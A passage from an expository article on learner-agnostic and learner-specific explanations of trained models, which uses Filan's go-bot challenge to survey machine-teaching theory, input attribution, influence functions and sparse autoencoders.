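# Learner-Agnostic and Learner-Specific Explanations of Trained Models

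## The go-bot challenge and the two kinds of explanation

An explanation of a trained machine-learning model can be learner-agnostic or learner-specific. The learner is the person or model meant to learn from the explanation. A learner-agnostic explanation is a single explanation chosen to work well across a range of learners. A learner-specific explanation is chosen for a given learner, so different learners may get different ones. Jacob Pfau proposed the two terms in a comment on a May 2021 forum post about a program that plays the board game go.

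### Models, activations and explanations

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called parameters, that nobody wrote by hand. A training process adjusts the parameters over a great many examples until the model's outputs are good, after which they stay fixed. When the trained model runs on an input, such as a position on a go board, it computes successive layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, which vary with the input, and it produces an output from the last layer. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

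An explanation here is, broadly, anything made from a model to increase a learner's knowledge. It could be a picture that marks the stones that led to a particular output, a list of training games, a written rule, a short program or a course of lessons. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for success. They define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with the network.

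People mostly want a model for its outputs. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, has described a different use under the name "microscope AI", in which people train a model to predict a large body of data, look inside it to find out what it has learned, and leave any action on that knowledge to humans. He contrasts Google Translate, which gives the user a translation, with an imagined interface that would show all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the translation model. This use is most attractive where models outperform people. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a model that outperforms every human-designed tool in some science probably represents something about the world that nobody yet knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the same field, extends the hope of learning from such models to chess and go. Asked about AlphaGo Zero, a go program that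 learned by playing itself, Olah guessed that it must have abstractions human players lack. He hoped that people could understand them with effort, and called all of this wild speculation.

### Filan's challenge

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and compete to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean master Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and programs have moved further ahead of human players since. KataGo is the strongest program that anyone can download. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is ahead, with a search through possible continuations.

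In *Challenge*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Filan (2021) asked readers to know "literally everything" that the best go bot knows about go. The bot had to be the best one available at the time, or a version so close in rating that the difference was barely detectable statistically. Anyone who fully understood a bot that had been the best at some point after the post, but no longer was, would earn a "silver medal". Contestants who found KataGo too opaque could build a more understandable bot, provided it was also the best.

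Filan gave two signs of success. The winner should be able to predict how the bot would respond to a novel strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves, without playing the game out. The winner should also be able to write a new program that plays just like the bot without copying its numbers. He chose go because a bot that plays it has to plan, whereas much interpretability work had dealt with networks that only recognise images. Go also has some existing theory, including the symmetries of the board and optimal play in the late endgame. In the comments, he guessed that the task would take at least ten person-years and acknowledged that it might not be realistic.

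Playing well against a bot is a different achievement, as a match in July 2026 illustrates. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points to him. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, the bot's second move of the first game was an unconventional approach that Shin said made a month of preparation useless. He lost that game and won the other two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes a professional commentator who credited ten years of training with AI and thought that even three stones would have been hard without it. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the go teacher Nate Morse, who said, for example, that Shin got safely through a notoriously complicated corner sequence in the second game because he had memorised KataGo's answers to it. So the best human player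 has learned a great deal from the bot's outputs, but one odd move could still catch him unprepared. Morse also thought that the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games, so the result is a poor measure of how much of the gap people have closed.

### Why readers doubted it

One worry was that the bot's knowledge might not compress into something a person could hold in mind. The commenter interstice suggested that much of it could be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features that happens to predict winning. There might be no shorter way to state the weights, since they are just the ones that predict best. The challenge would look more feasible if "here the model takes a giant weighted sum" counted as understanding that step, but nobody could play from such a description. Donald Hobson raised a related difficulty about rewriting the bot from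 scratch. Two bots trained from different random starting points may play equally well and still choose different moves in many positions, and a person could only copy those differences, not rediscover them from a principle. Filan replied that he would accept an inexact description if it captured all the relevant details.

A later study of KataGo, *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023), bears on the first worry. It aimed to teach people Go using the part of KataGo that estimates the chance of winning. Zhou and colleagues picked ten stones in a position, five of each colour, and recorded how the estimate changed when they removed each possible combination. From this they computed, for each set of stones, the effect that arises only when the whole set is on the board, along with effects that any one stone in the set can trigger. Between 80% and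 85% of these effects were negligible, so a fairly short list of patterns reproduces the network's estimates for those ten stones in a single position. But most of the patterns that mattered involved many stones, and patterns of that size tend to belong to only one position. In one example, three-stone patterns carried over to a second board and an eight-stone pattern did not. Zhou and colleagues attributed part of this complexity to a bias in the training data and looked for ways to correct it. They stopped at ten stones because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of stones. These results give interstice's worry some support, because knowledge that compresses well for each position may still not compress into anything a player could use across games.

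The other main doubt concerned the word "know". Richard Ngo asked Filan to restate the challenge without it. On some readings, Ngo thought, the goal was wildly unmanageable, like turning an athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of propositions. Filan answered that the propositions should cover the instincts, but that they could be as simple as "it's a good idea to do x in case y". Ngo replied that this came close to reviving the hand-written rule systems of early AI. The two also disagreed about which parts of the system have knowledge. Ngo accepted that the trained network knows things about go, roughly as a dog knows things about running, but he denied that the training program knows even the rules it applies. Filan thought that a program able to simulate the game and pick the winner clearly contains the rules. They did not settle the disagreement, and Filan added to his list of possible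 objections that perhaps one should not issue such a challenge without first defining what it means for a bot to know something.

### Two proposals for meeting it

A commenter called Nisan made two suggestions that avoid some of these problems. The first was to take "know" in a "lazy" sense. No one could hold all of a good bot's knowledge in mind at once, but a question-answering system might correctly explain, on request, any game, move, position or principle as the bot understands it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, noted that this version works even for chess endgame tables, which list the outcome of every position with only a few pieces left. The tables are far too large to learn and no simple theory explains them, but each entry is easy to understand, such as that a given position is a win for white. But the user still has to come up with a relevant question, as another commenter,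 Adam Shimi, observed in the thread under Filan's post.

Nisan's second suggestion started from Filan's remark that it might almost be enough for a go professional to know everything the bot knows. Shimi objected that a massive transcript of the bot's knowledge would be useless to a professional. Nisan then asked whether one could compress the knowledge into, say, a one-year training programme, and gave two reasons for optimism. Some of the information in the bot is not knowledge, so the teacher can discard it. The teacher can express the rest in concepts that professionals already have, which shortens the lesson without losing anything.

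That second saving depends on both the pupil and the bot. Go players share a rich vocabulary for shapes, sequences and threats. A lesson that uses it is short for a professional, but a beginner can't understand it. Human concepts also help only where they match what the bot computes. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) reports that researchers knew relatively little about whether go programs rely on units like those human players use. Chess looked more promising, since *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) found many human concepts represented in a self-taught program.

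### Pfau's distinction

Pfau raised this dependence in a comment, asking Filan whether the challenge called for a learner-agnostic or a learner-specific explanation. He wrote that traditional interpretability tools are meant to be learner-agnostic, but that the most efficient way to explain something draws on the learner's existing knowledge and inductive biases, which are its tendencies to generalise from examples in some ways rather than others. When Filan asked what the terms meant, Pfau explained them with a hypothetical numerical score for how well an explanation of a given model serves a given learner. A learner-agnostic explainer looks for the single explanation with the best overall score across many learners, while a learner-specific explainer looks for the best explanation for a particular learner.

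He then sorted some existing methods. He classed three as learner-agnostic: influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output; input-sensitivity methods, which measure how the output changes when the input does; and automated concept discovery, which searches a model's activations for recurring patterns that people might recognise. He named only probing as learner-specific, and only with a "maybe". In probing, researchers train a small model, the probe, to read a chosen property from another model's activations. He also sketched his own learner-specific method for go. It would search the bot's training history for the point at which it began to choose a better move than a particular professional would, and show that professional the games from which the bot had learned the improvement.

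Pfau offered three conjectures along with the terms:

- With learner-agnostic explanations, the go challenge is close to impossible. With learner-specific ones it would still take something more than an interpretability method, and better models of how people learn would help.
- As models grow more complex, explanations will probably have to become more learner-specific to work reasonably well.
- Learner-agnostic explanations may be enough for general questions, such as whether a model is pursuing a mesa-objective. This is a goal that the trained model itself pursues, which may differ from the one its training rewarded. A go bot rewarded for winning might, for instance, have come to aim at capturing stones, because in training the two usually went together.

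He gave no proof or experiment for any of them. The third is plausible on its face, since the answer to such a question can be a single sentence, which leaves little room for tailoring. The first depends heavily on the range of learners. An explanation that must serve both beginners and champions cannot use the champions' vocabulary, and so gives up the second of Nisan's savings. If the learners are all professional players, a single explanation can use everything they have in common. Pfau cited Nisan's training programme as an example of a learner-specific explanation, but one syllabus for all professionals is learner-agnostic with respect to professionals, so the two kinds are better thought of as the ends of a scale.

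Filan replied that if "learner" meant the human and not the trained model, a method could be learner-specific and still succeed at the challenge. As he had set it, the challenge required that somebody know what the bot knows, so an explanation that worked for only one dedicated team would meet it.

### A similar-sounding distinction

Learner-agnostic and learner-specific explanations are easily confused with what interpretability researchers call model-agnostic and model-specific methods, terms that concern the model under study. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it applies to any model. LIME, a widely used example, varies an input, observes the output and fits a simple model to the results. A model-specific method relies on the internals of a certain type of network. Grad-CAM, for example, uses gradients inside an image classifier to mark the regions of a picture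 that influenced the classification. Both LIME and Grad-CAM are learner-agnostic, because every viewer gets the same result. A go teacher who has only watched KataGo's moves, and who picks lessons from them to suit one pupil, gives a learner-specific explanation while treating the bot as a black box.

Pfau proposed the distinction in a forum comment, where he prefaced his definition by saying he was unsure how best to formalise the intuition. The relevant evidence comes from research that mostly does not use his terms. For example, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, write of "personalized" explanation and propose an artificial agent that remembers its interactions with a user to estimate which parts of its knowledge will be new to that person. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (2026) calls the recipient the "explainee" and holds that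 explanations are more likely to support learning when they fit what the explainee already knows.

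## Scoring one explanation against many learners

Pfau's hypothetical quality score, R, takes a model M, a learner L and an explanation e. He left open how to measure it. For a go bot, R could be the share of new positions in which a learner who has studied the explanation correctly predicts the bot's move.

A learner-specific explanation is the candidate e that maximizes R(M, L, e) for a given learner L. A learner-agnostic explanation requires a population of learners, some idea of how common each one is, and a rule for combining their scores into one number. Pfau mentioned two rules. Under the mean rule, the explainer picks the explanation with the highest average score across the population. Under the worst-case rule, the explainer picks the explanation whose lowest score from any learner is highest. Pfau thought of the worst-case rule as a search for the most accessible explanation.

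### The tailoring gain

If the explainer knows who the learner is, tailoring can never lower the average score. Take the best single explanation, e*. When the explainer turns to a particular learner, e* is still among the candidates, so the best explanation for that learner scores at least as high as e* does. This holds for every learner, so it holds for the average. The tailoring gain is the size of the improvement:

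gain = mean over L of [max over e of R(M, L, e)] − max over e of [mean over L of R(M, L, e)]

The gain is zero only when one explanation is best, or tied for best, for everyone in the population. Decision theorists call this gain the expected value of perfect information, which here is the value of learning who the learner is before choosing an explanation. Tailoring the explanation to each learner also cannot lower the worst-case score, because no learner scores lower than they would have with e*.

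Suppose three learners, A, B and C, are equally common, and there are three candidate explanations with these invented scores:

| | A | B | C | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| Explanation 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Explanation 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.4 |
| Each learner's best | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.5 |

Explanation 2 wins under the mean rule, and explanation 3 wins under the worst-case rule. Tailoring averages 0.73, so the tailoring gain is 0.23. Explanation 1 has the highest single score in the table but wins under neither rule. It would win under the mean rule, with an average of about 0.53, if A made up half of the population. The worst-case rule does not depend on how common each learner is, so one very unusual learner can decide the result for everybody.

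Both rules compare scores between learners, so they require R to mean the same thing for every learner. An extra 0.1 for a beginner has to be worth as much as an extra 0.1 for a champion, and whoever defines the score has to decide whether it is.

### Mistaking one learner for another

An explainer often has to guess who the learner is. Suppose the guess is right with probability p, and a misidentified learner gets one of the other two explanations at random. Misidentified learners then average 0.35 (A), 0.30 (B) and 0.25 (C), or 0.30 overall, which is worse than giving everyone the same explanation, whichever of the three it is. Tailoring averages 0.73p + 0.30(1 − p), which beats giving everyone explanation 2 only when p is above about 46%. Guessing at random would be right 33% of the time. At the break-even point the two policies have the same average, but tailoring doubles A's expected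 score from 0.30 to 0.60 and cuts B's from 0.80 to 0.53.

An explainer who knows how unreliable the guesses are can do better than always following them. At p = 45%, always following the guess averages just under 0.50, while giving explanation 1 to apparent As and explanation 2 to everyone else averages 0.51. Explanation 3 is worth giving to an apparent C only if the guesses are right more than 60% of the time, and below 43% the best policy is to give everyone explanation 2. An unreliable guess therefore does harm on average only when the explainer trusts it too much.

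### Explaining with examples

Researchers in machine teaching have worked out problems of this kind with explicit learners. The explanation is usually a set of labelled examples, and the learner is a learning algorithm. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the field with ordinary machine learning, which starts from data and looks for a model. In machine teaching, the explainer already has the model and looks for data that will lead the learner to it. The paper's example is a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic but cannot put that knowledge directly into a student's mind, so must choose rock samples to show. Someone who wants to pass on what KataGo has learned is in a similar position, since a go player can't absorb the network's parameters but can study positions.

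*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) gives a simple example. A learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers below the threshold are labelled negative and the rest positive. A learner who sees random labelled numbers needs on the order of 1,000 of them to get within 0.001 of the threshold. A learner who can choose numbers and ask for their labels can halve the remaining interval each time, and needs about ten. An explainer who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

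Two points work for a wide range of learners, because any threshold that fits both labels lies between them, though learners differ in which threshold they choose. Suppose the explainer places a negative point at distance d below the correct threshold and a positive point at distance d above it. The "edge" learner adopts the lowest positive point it has seen as its threshold, so its error is d and the explainer should make d tiny. The "midpoint" learner chooses the point halfway between the two, which is correct for any d, but it cannot distinguish points less than 0.05 apart, so d must be at least 0.025. If both learners get the same pair, the edge learner's error is therefore at least 0.025. With separate pairs, its error can be arbitrarily small, and the midpoint learner still has none.

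If the explainer can place the points unevenly, the positive point can go 0.0125 above the threshold and the negative point 0.0375 below it, which keeps them 0.05 apart. The edge learner then errs by 0.0125 on the high side and the midpoint learner by 0.0125 on the low side. The average error is the same as before, but the worst error is half as large, so the uneven pair scores better under the worst-case rule and the same under the mean rule. Zhu also considered a learner with poor perception, such as a child or a robot, but modelled the difficulty as a penalty that rises as the points get closer, with no fixed limit on how close they can be. The best pair for that learner is also some distance apart.

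*Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) studies learners that infer a goal from demonstrations but have their own preferences or physical constraints. It reports that demonstrations chosen to account for these did significantly better than "learner-agnostic teaching", both in theory and in experiments.

### Teaching dimension

How many examples does an explainer need without knowing how the learner learns? Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced a measure for this. A concept, in their sense, is a rule that labels every item positive or negative. The learner knows a class C of possible concepts and has to find out which one is the target. A teaching sequence for a concept is a list of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other concept in C. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the concept that is hardest to teach:

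TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of [min over teaching sequences T for c of the length of T]

A consistent learner adopts only concepts that fit the examples it has seen. After seeing a teaching sequence, it must adopt the target, because no other concept in C fits the examples. The sequence is therefore a learner-agnostic explanation for the population of all consistent learners with the class C, and even the worst of them makes no errors.

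It can also be very long. For example, a class over 100 items might consist of the concept "every item is positive" and, for each item, the concept "every item except this one is positive". The explainer can teach any of the 100 concepts with an exception by showing the exception, but has to show all 100 items to teach "every item is positive", because any item left out might be the exception. Goldman and Kearns used a class of this kind to show that the teaching dimension can be one less than the number of concepts, which is the maximum. They also proved that whenever the teaching dimension is this high, removing one hard-to-teach concept reduces it to one.

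A learner that assumes there is no exception until it sees one would need no examples. An explainer who knows this can leave out all 100 when tailoring the explanation. Zhu and colleagues describe more general models of teaching that use this kind of knowledge. The explainer and the learner share an order of preference over the concepts, so the examples only have to rule out the concepts ranked above the target. Teaching under these models requires fewer examples than the classical teaching dimension.

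The saving depends on the learner accepting something the examples do not establish. Goldman and Kearns describe a variant by Jackson and Tomkins in which the explainer may choose examples for a particular learner, but no adversarial explainer can make that learner adopt a concept that contradicts the examples. In that model, knowing the learner did not help, and the explainer still had to rule out every other concept.

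### Teaching a class, and splitting it

Sometimes no single lesson can be exactly right for everyone. Zhu and colleagues show this with ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that pulls the estimated slope towards zero. For a line through the origin, the learner estimates the slope as

Σxy / (λ + Σx²)

where the sums run over the examples (x, y) and λ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose the true slope is 1. To teach it to a learner with λ = 1, the explainer can show the single point (1, 2). That point is well above the true line, but the pull towards zero brings the estimate to exactly 1. A learner with λ = 2 gets a slope of 2/3 from the same point. Adding more points can't fix this completely, because two learners who see the same examples and have different values of λ always arrive at different slopes, unless both slopes are zero.

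*No Learner Left Behind* (Zhu, Liu and Lopes, 2017) requires only approximate success. It defines the class teaching dimension as the smallest number of examples that brings every learner in the class within a chosen tolerance of the target. The paper works out this number for ridge regression and for learners who estimate an average by updating a prior guess. In both cases, the number depends on how far apart the two most extreme learners are, not on how many learners there are, because a lesson that is good enough for both extremes is good enough for everyone between them.

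They then let the explainer split the learners into groups and give each group its own lesson. Their simulation had 1,000 ridge regression learners, with λ between 0.1 and 10, a true slope of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1 either way. The total number of examples, counting each group's lesson once, depended heavily on the split:

| How the explainer divides the 1,000 learners | Examples in all |
|---|---|
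| One lesson for everyone | 45 |
| 12 groups of similar learners, with the best boundaries | 12 |
| About 20 equal-sized groups of similar learners | 21 |
| A separate lesson for each learner | 1,000 |

The single lesson consists of 45 copies of the point (1, 1.101). Repeating the point works because a large enough sum in the denominator makes the differences in λ negligible. In the best split, each group needs only one example. The group with the strongest pull gets the point (1, 10.496), which would badly mislead a learner with a weak pull. Splitting the learners at random did not help, because each group contained nearly the full range of learners and needed about as many examples as the whole class.

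The gain from splitting also depends on how much weight learners give their prior guesses. Suppose the learners who update a prior guess start with guesses spread over a range of 2, and the tolerance is 0.1. If each learner gives its prior guess as much weight as one example, the formulas in *No Learner Left Behind* give 9 examples for a shared lesson and 5 for the best split. If the prior guess has the weight of ten examples, a shared lesson takes 90 and the best split takes 10. The best shared lesson has the same average as one aimed at a learner halfway between the two extremes, which gives some support to the classroom habit of teaching to the middle.

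Zhu, Liu and Lopes assume that the explainer knows every learner's algorithm exactly, and they do not suggest that real students are this simple. Still, splitting learners into a few groups can capture most of the gain from tailoring in other settings too. In the example with learners A, B and C, an explainer who gives explanation 1 to A and explanation 2 to both B and C averages 0.70. A separate explanation for C would add only 0.03.

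### Why "agnostic" needs a population

No explanation works for every learner, because for any explanation one can describe a learner who draws the wrong conclusion from it, such as a program that swaps positive and negative labels. If the population includes all conceivable learners, every explanation therefore gets the lowest possible worst-case score, and the worst-case rule ranks them all equally. The mean rule also ranks them equally if there are finitely many explanations and conclusions, R depends only on the conclusion a learner reaches, and every way of assigning conclusions to explanations is equally common among the learners. Whichever explanation the learners receive, their conclusions are then spread evenly over all the possibilities.

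An explanation is learner-agnostic only with respect to a chosen population. Even the seemingly broad population of Goldman and Kearns leaves out learners who forget examples, misread labels or start from a different class of concepts. The choice of population can also change which explanation scores best. If we remove learner B from the earlier example, the mean rule selects explanation 1 instead of explanation 2. Explanation 1 now averages 0.50, compared with 0.45 for explanation 3 and 0.35 for explanation 2.

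A broad population of learners can require many examples even when each learner alone needs only a few. *Teaching a black-box learner*, by Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, proves this with 2k items that each have k features. An item's features are either all positive numbers or all negative numbers, and the learner has to tell the two kinds of item apart. Each learner looks at only one feature and tries to find the threshold on it, so an explainer who knows which feature that is needs only two examples. An explainer who doesn't know has to show all 2k items. For each feature, a different positive item is closest to the threshold. If the explainer leaves that item out, a learner who looks at that feature can set the threshold too high and get the item wrong. With 50 features, an explainer who doesn't know the learner's feature needs 100 examples instead of 2.

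This somewhat supports Pfau's pessimism about learner-agnostic explanations of a go bot. But Dasgupta and colleagues chose the items to make the problem as hard as possible, and go professionals have far more in common than learners who each look at a different feature.

### Why explanations need a limit

The set of candidate explanations also needs a limit. Anyone can download KataGo's parameters, and if explanations were judged only by how well they predict KataGo, the parameters would be a perfect explanation for any computer that can run them. The tailoring gain across a population of such computers would be zero because the same file would be best for all of them, but no person would know any more about go.

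In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) score explanations by how much they help a learner predict a model's outputs on new inputs. They point out that, under this measure, an explanation that handed over all of the model's weights could score perfectly. They consider the full weights a reasonable explanation for a simple model, such as a linear one with a few parameters. For larger models, their first remedy is to allow only forms that people can understand, such as highlighted passages in a text. Their second is to use a varied set of learners, including some that could not simply copy the model's weights because their architecture is different. They also suggest averaging the benefit over a distribution of learners.

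A limit on length alone would not be enough, because an explainer and a learner can agree on a code. Zhu points out that a single example placed exactly on the threshold could teach it to a learner who knows to read the example's position as the answer. Zhu and colleagues give a more extreme case. The explainer and the learner number all the concepts and all the items in advance, and the explainer teaches concept number 57 by showing item number 57, whatever its label. Every concept, however complicated, then takes one example. Theorists call such arrangements collusion, although the term has no generally accepted definition.

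Goldman and Kearns rule out collusion by requiring that the examples work for every consistent learner. A private code would fail this test because other learners could not decode it. Pruthi and colleagues' second remedy gives similar protection. Tailoring removes that protection, and the tailoring gain does not measure the loss. An explainer that searches for whatever gives one learner the highest score may find a code that only that learner can decode. A learner-specific explanation therefore needs a restriction on its form even more than a learner-agnostic one does.

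The explainer can limit length by setting a maximum, by subtracting a penalty for each example from the score, or by fixing the score that the learner must reach and looking for the shortest explanation that achieves it. How tight the limit is also affects how much tailoring matters, as another of Zhu's examples shows. The explainer wants to teach that three categories make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a population. The learner's prior belief is equivalent to having already seen six members of the first category, three of the second and one of the third, so it expects the first to be the largest. Without a penalty, the method selects 3,215 examples in almost exactly the true proportions, enough to overwhelm the prior belief. With a penalty for each example, the best lesson has only ten, with none from the first category, two from the second and eight from the third.

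That short lesson misrepresents the population to correct one learner's bias. It moves this learner's estimates to 30%, 25% and 45%, whereas ten examples in the true proportions would leave them at 35%, 30% and 35%. But a learner who already believed in the right proportions, just as firmly, would end up at 5%, 25% and 70% after the same lesson. A long explanation can serve both learners well, but a short one has to favour one of them.

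### One reusable explanation or many

An explainer has to produce a reusable explanation only once, however many learners use it. Suppose each distinct explanation costs c to produce, identifying a learner costs q, and both are in the same units as R. If N learners need K different explanations between them and the tailoring gain is G, tailoring is worthwhile when

N(G − q) > (K − 1)c

In the example with A, B and C, using three explanations gives a gain of 0.23 per learner. If producing an explanation costs 10 and identifying a learner costs 0.03, tailoring becomes worthwhile at about 100 learners. Giving explanation 1 to A and explanation 2 to the other two reduces the gain to 0.20, but tailoring then becomes worthwhile at about 60 learners. If every learner needs a different explanation, K equals N and a larger audience barely helps. For large N, this full personalisation is worthwhile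 only if the gain per learner exceeds c + q, so either explanations must cost little to produce or the gains must be very large.

The time learners spend studying also matters. In the simulation of 1,000 ridge regression learners, a shared lesson requires 45 examples from the explainer, but every learner has to study all 45, for a total of 45,000. With 12 groups or full personalisation, each learner studies one example, for a total of 1,000. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2018) studies this trade-off when learners with different starting points and learning rates all receive the same examples. To bring N such learners within ε of the target in a d-dimensional problem, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to min(d, N) log(1/ε). Adding learners beyond d therefore doesn't raise the bound. For a single learner the bound is proportional to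 log(1/ε), so someone in a large class may have to study up to d times as many examples as in private lessons. The paper also shows that its teaching strategy still works when the explainer has only noisy information about the learners.

An explainer can also mix shared and individual material. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) gives a method for doing this with learners that infer a goal from demonstrations, the same kind of learner considered in *Learner-aware Teaching*. The explainer works out which demonstrations each learner needs, shows the whole class those that are compatible across learners, and gives the remaining demonstrations individually. When two learners need demonstrations that contradict each other, the explainer has to teach them individually.

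Identifying the learner can take more work than any other step. An explainer who does not know the learner's λ in ridge regression can ask it to predict a new point and estimate λ from the answer. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the explainer knows almost nothing about how the learner works, except a limit on how many concepts it might be considering. Their explainer gives a few examples, tests the learner on every item, adds examples chosen mainly from the items it keeps getting wrong, and repeats until there are no mistakes. The resulting lesson is longer than the shortest possible one for that learner by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items times the logarithm of the number of concepts. For large problems, this can be far shorter than showing every item, which an explainer who cannot test the learner may have to do. But the learner has to answer every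 item in every round, so Dasgupta and colleagues consider the method better suited to machines than to people.

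## Methods that compute an explanation without a learner

Pfau classed three kinds of tool as learner-agnostic: input attribution, influence functions and concept discovery. Each takes a model and some data, and returns the same result no matter who reads it.

### Input attribution

An attribution method takes a model F, an input x and usually a baseline x′ (an input that represents the absence of information). It returns one number for each part of x. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels and the baseline is often a black image. For a Go network, the parts could be the stones and the baseline an empty board.

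The simplest number to use is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that part of the input changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate its weakness with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Moving from a baseline of 0 to x = 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so x gets no credit. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

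attribution to part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output. When the input has several parts, their attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program adds up gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line, which usually gives a result within 5% of the exact integral.

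A reader can learn from the result. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to predict what type of answer a question calls for. The attributions mostly matched rules people already used, such as that "how many" calls for a number. They also suggested another rule, that "total number" calls for a number too. And they showed that the network wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

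The choice of formula has some mathematical backing. Among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several other sets of axioms lead to the same formula, but each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Methods outside that class can assign credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which go from (0, 0) at the baseline to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the line. Another method raises the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

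Complete attributions can also fail to show how a model responds to small changes in its input. If the model has a single input, the attribution must equal F(x) − F(x′), whatever the function does near x. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at x. One model may still be rising at x while another has peaked and started to fall. Both get an attribution of 0.8, so a reader cannot tell whether raising x slightly would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every method that is both complete and linear. A linear method treats the inputs separately whenever the model does. Integrated gradients and the popular method SHAP have both properties. For models about as flexible as neural networks, such attributions alone cannot guarantee better than random guesses about what a change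 to one input would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew such a conclusion, taking attributions close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. The plain gradient fails on the flat function above, but it correctly describes the effect of very small changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question first and then run the model many times on altered inputs.

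Another limit of attribution for go is that a list with one number per stone cannot express a pattern. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network, and Zhou and colleagues found that most of the patterns that were important in KataGo involved many stones.

### Influence functions

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions from statistics into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The method takes a trained model, its training set and a test example. It returns one number for each training example, estimating how the model's loss (its error) on the test example would change if that training example had been given slightly more weight in training.

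The direct way to find out would be to retrain the model for every training example, which is far too slow. Koh and Liang instead assume that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss, and calculate how that minimum would move. If a training example z gets a small extra weight ε, the best parameters move by about −ε H⁻¹∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply it curves. Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss gives the influence:

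influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z from a training set of n examples amounts to setting ε to −1/n. For example, a model might learn one number by averaging ten others (its loss is half the squared distance, so H is 1). If the average is 5 and one of the ten numbers is 14, the formula predicts that removing the 14 would lower the average by (14 − 5)/10, or 0.9. The other nine numbers average 4, so the actual drop would be 1.

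The approximation is much less reliable for a large network, because the theory requires the loss to have a single minimum and training to reach it. H also has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters, so programs can only approximate its inverse. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues found that for neural networks the estimates often poorly match the effect of retraining. They more closely match the effect of adjusting the trained network while keeping it near its current parameters and predictions.

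Go bots that learn from their own games pose a further difficulty, because the formula holds all the other games fixed when it removes one. Without an early game, the bot would have developed a little differently and played different games later. The method can still rank games by their estimated effect on a given move. Pfau's proposal for teaching a professional is a learner-specific variant that picks games to suit that player.

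### Sparse autoencoders

Concept discovery starts from a model's activations, without a list of concepts to look for. Individual neurons make poor units of analysis because most respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few features are active at a time. Each feature would then be a direction in activation space that involves many neurons.

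A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f of values, usually much longer than x, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

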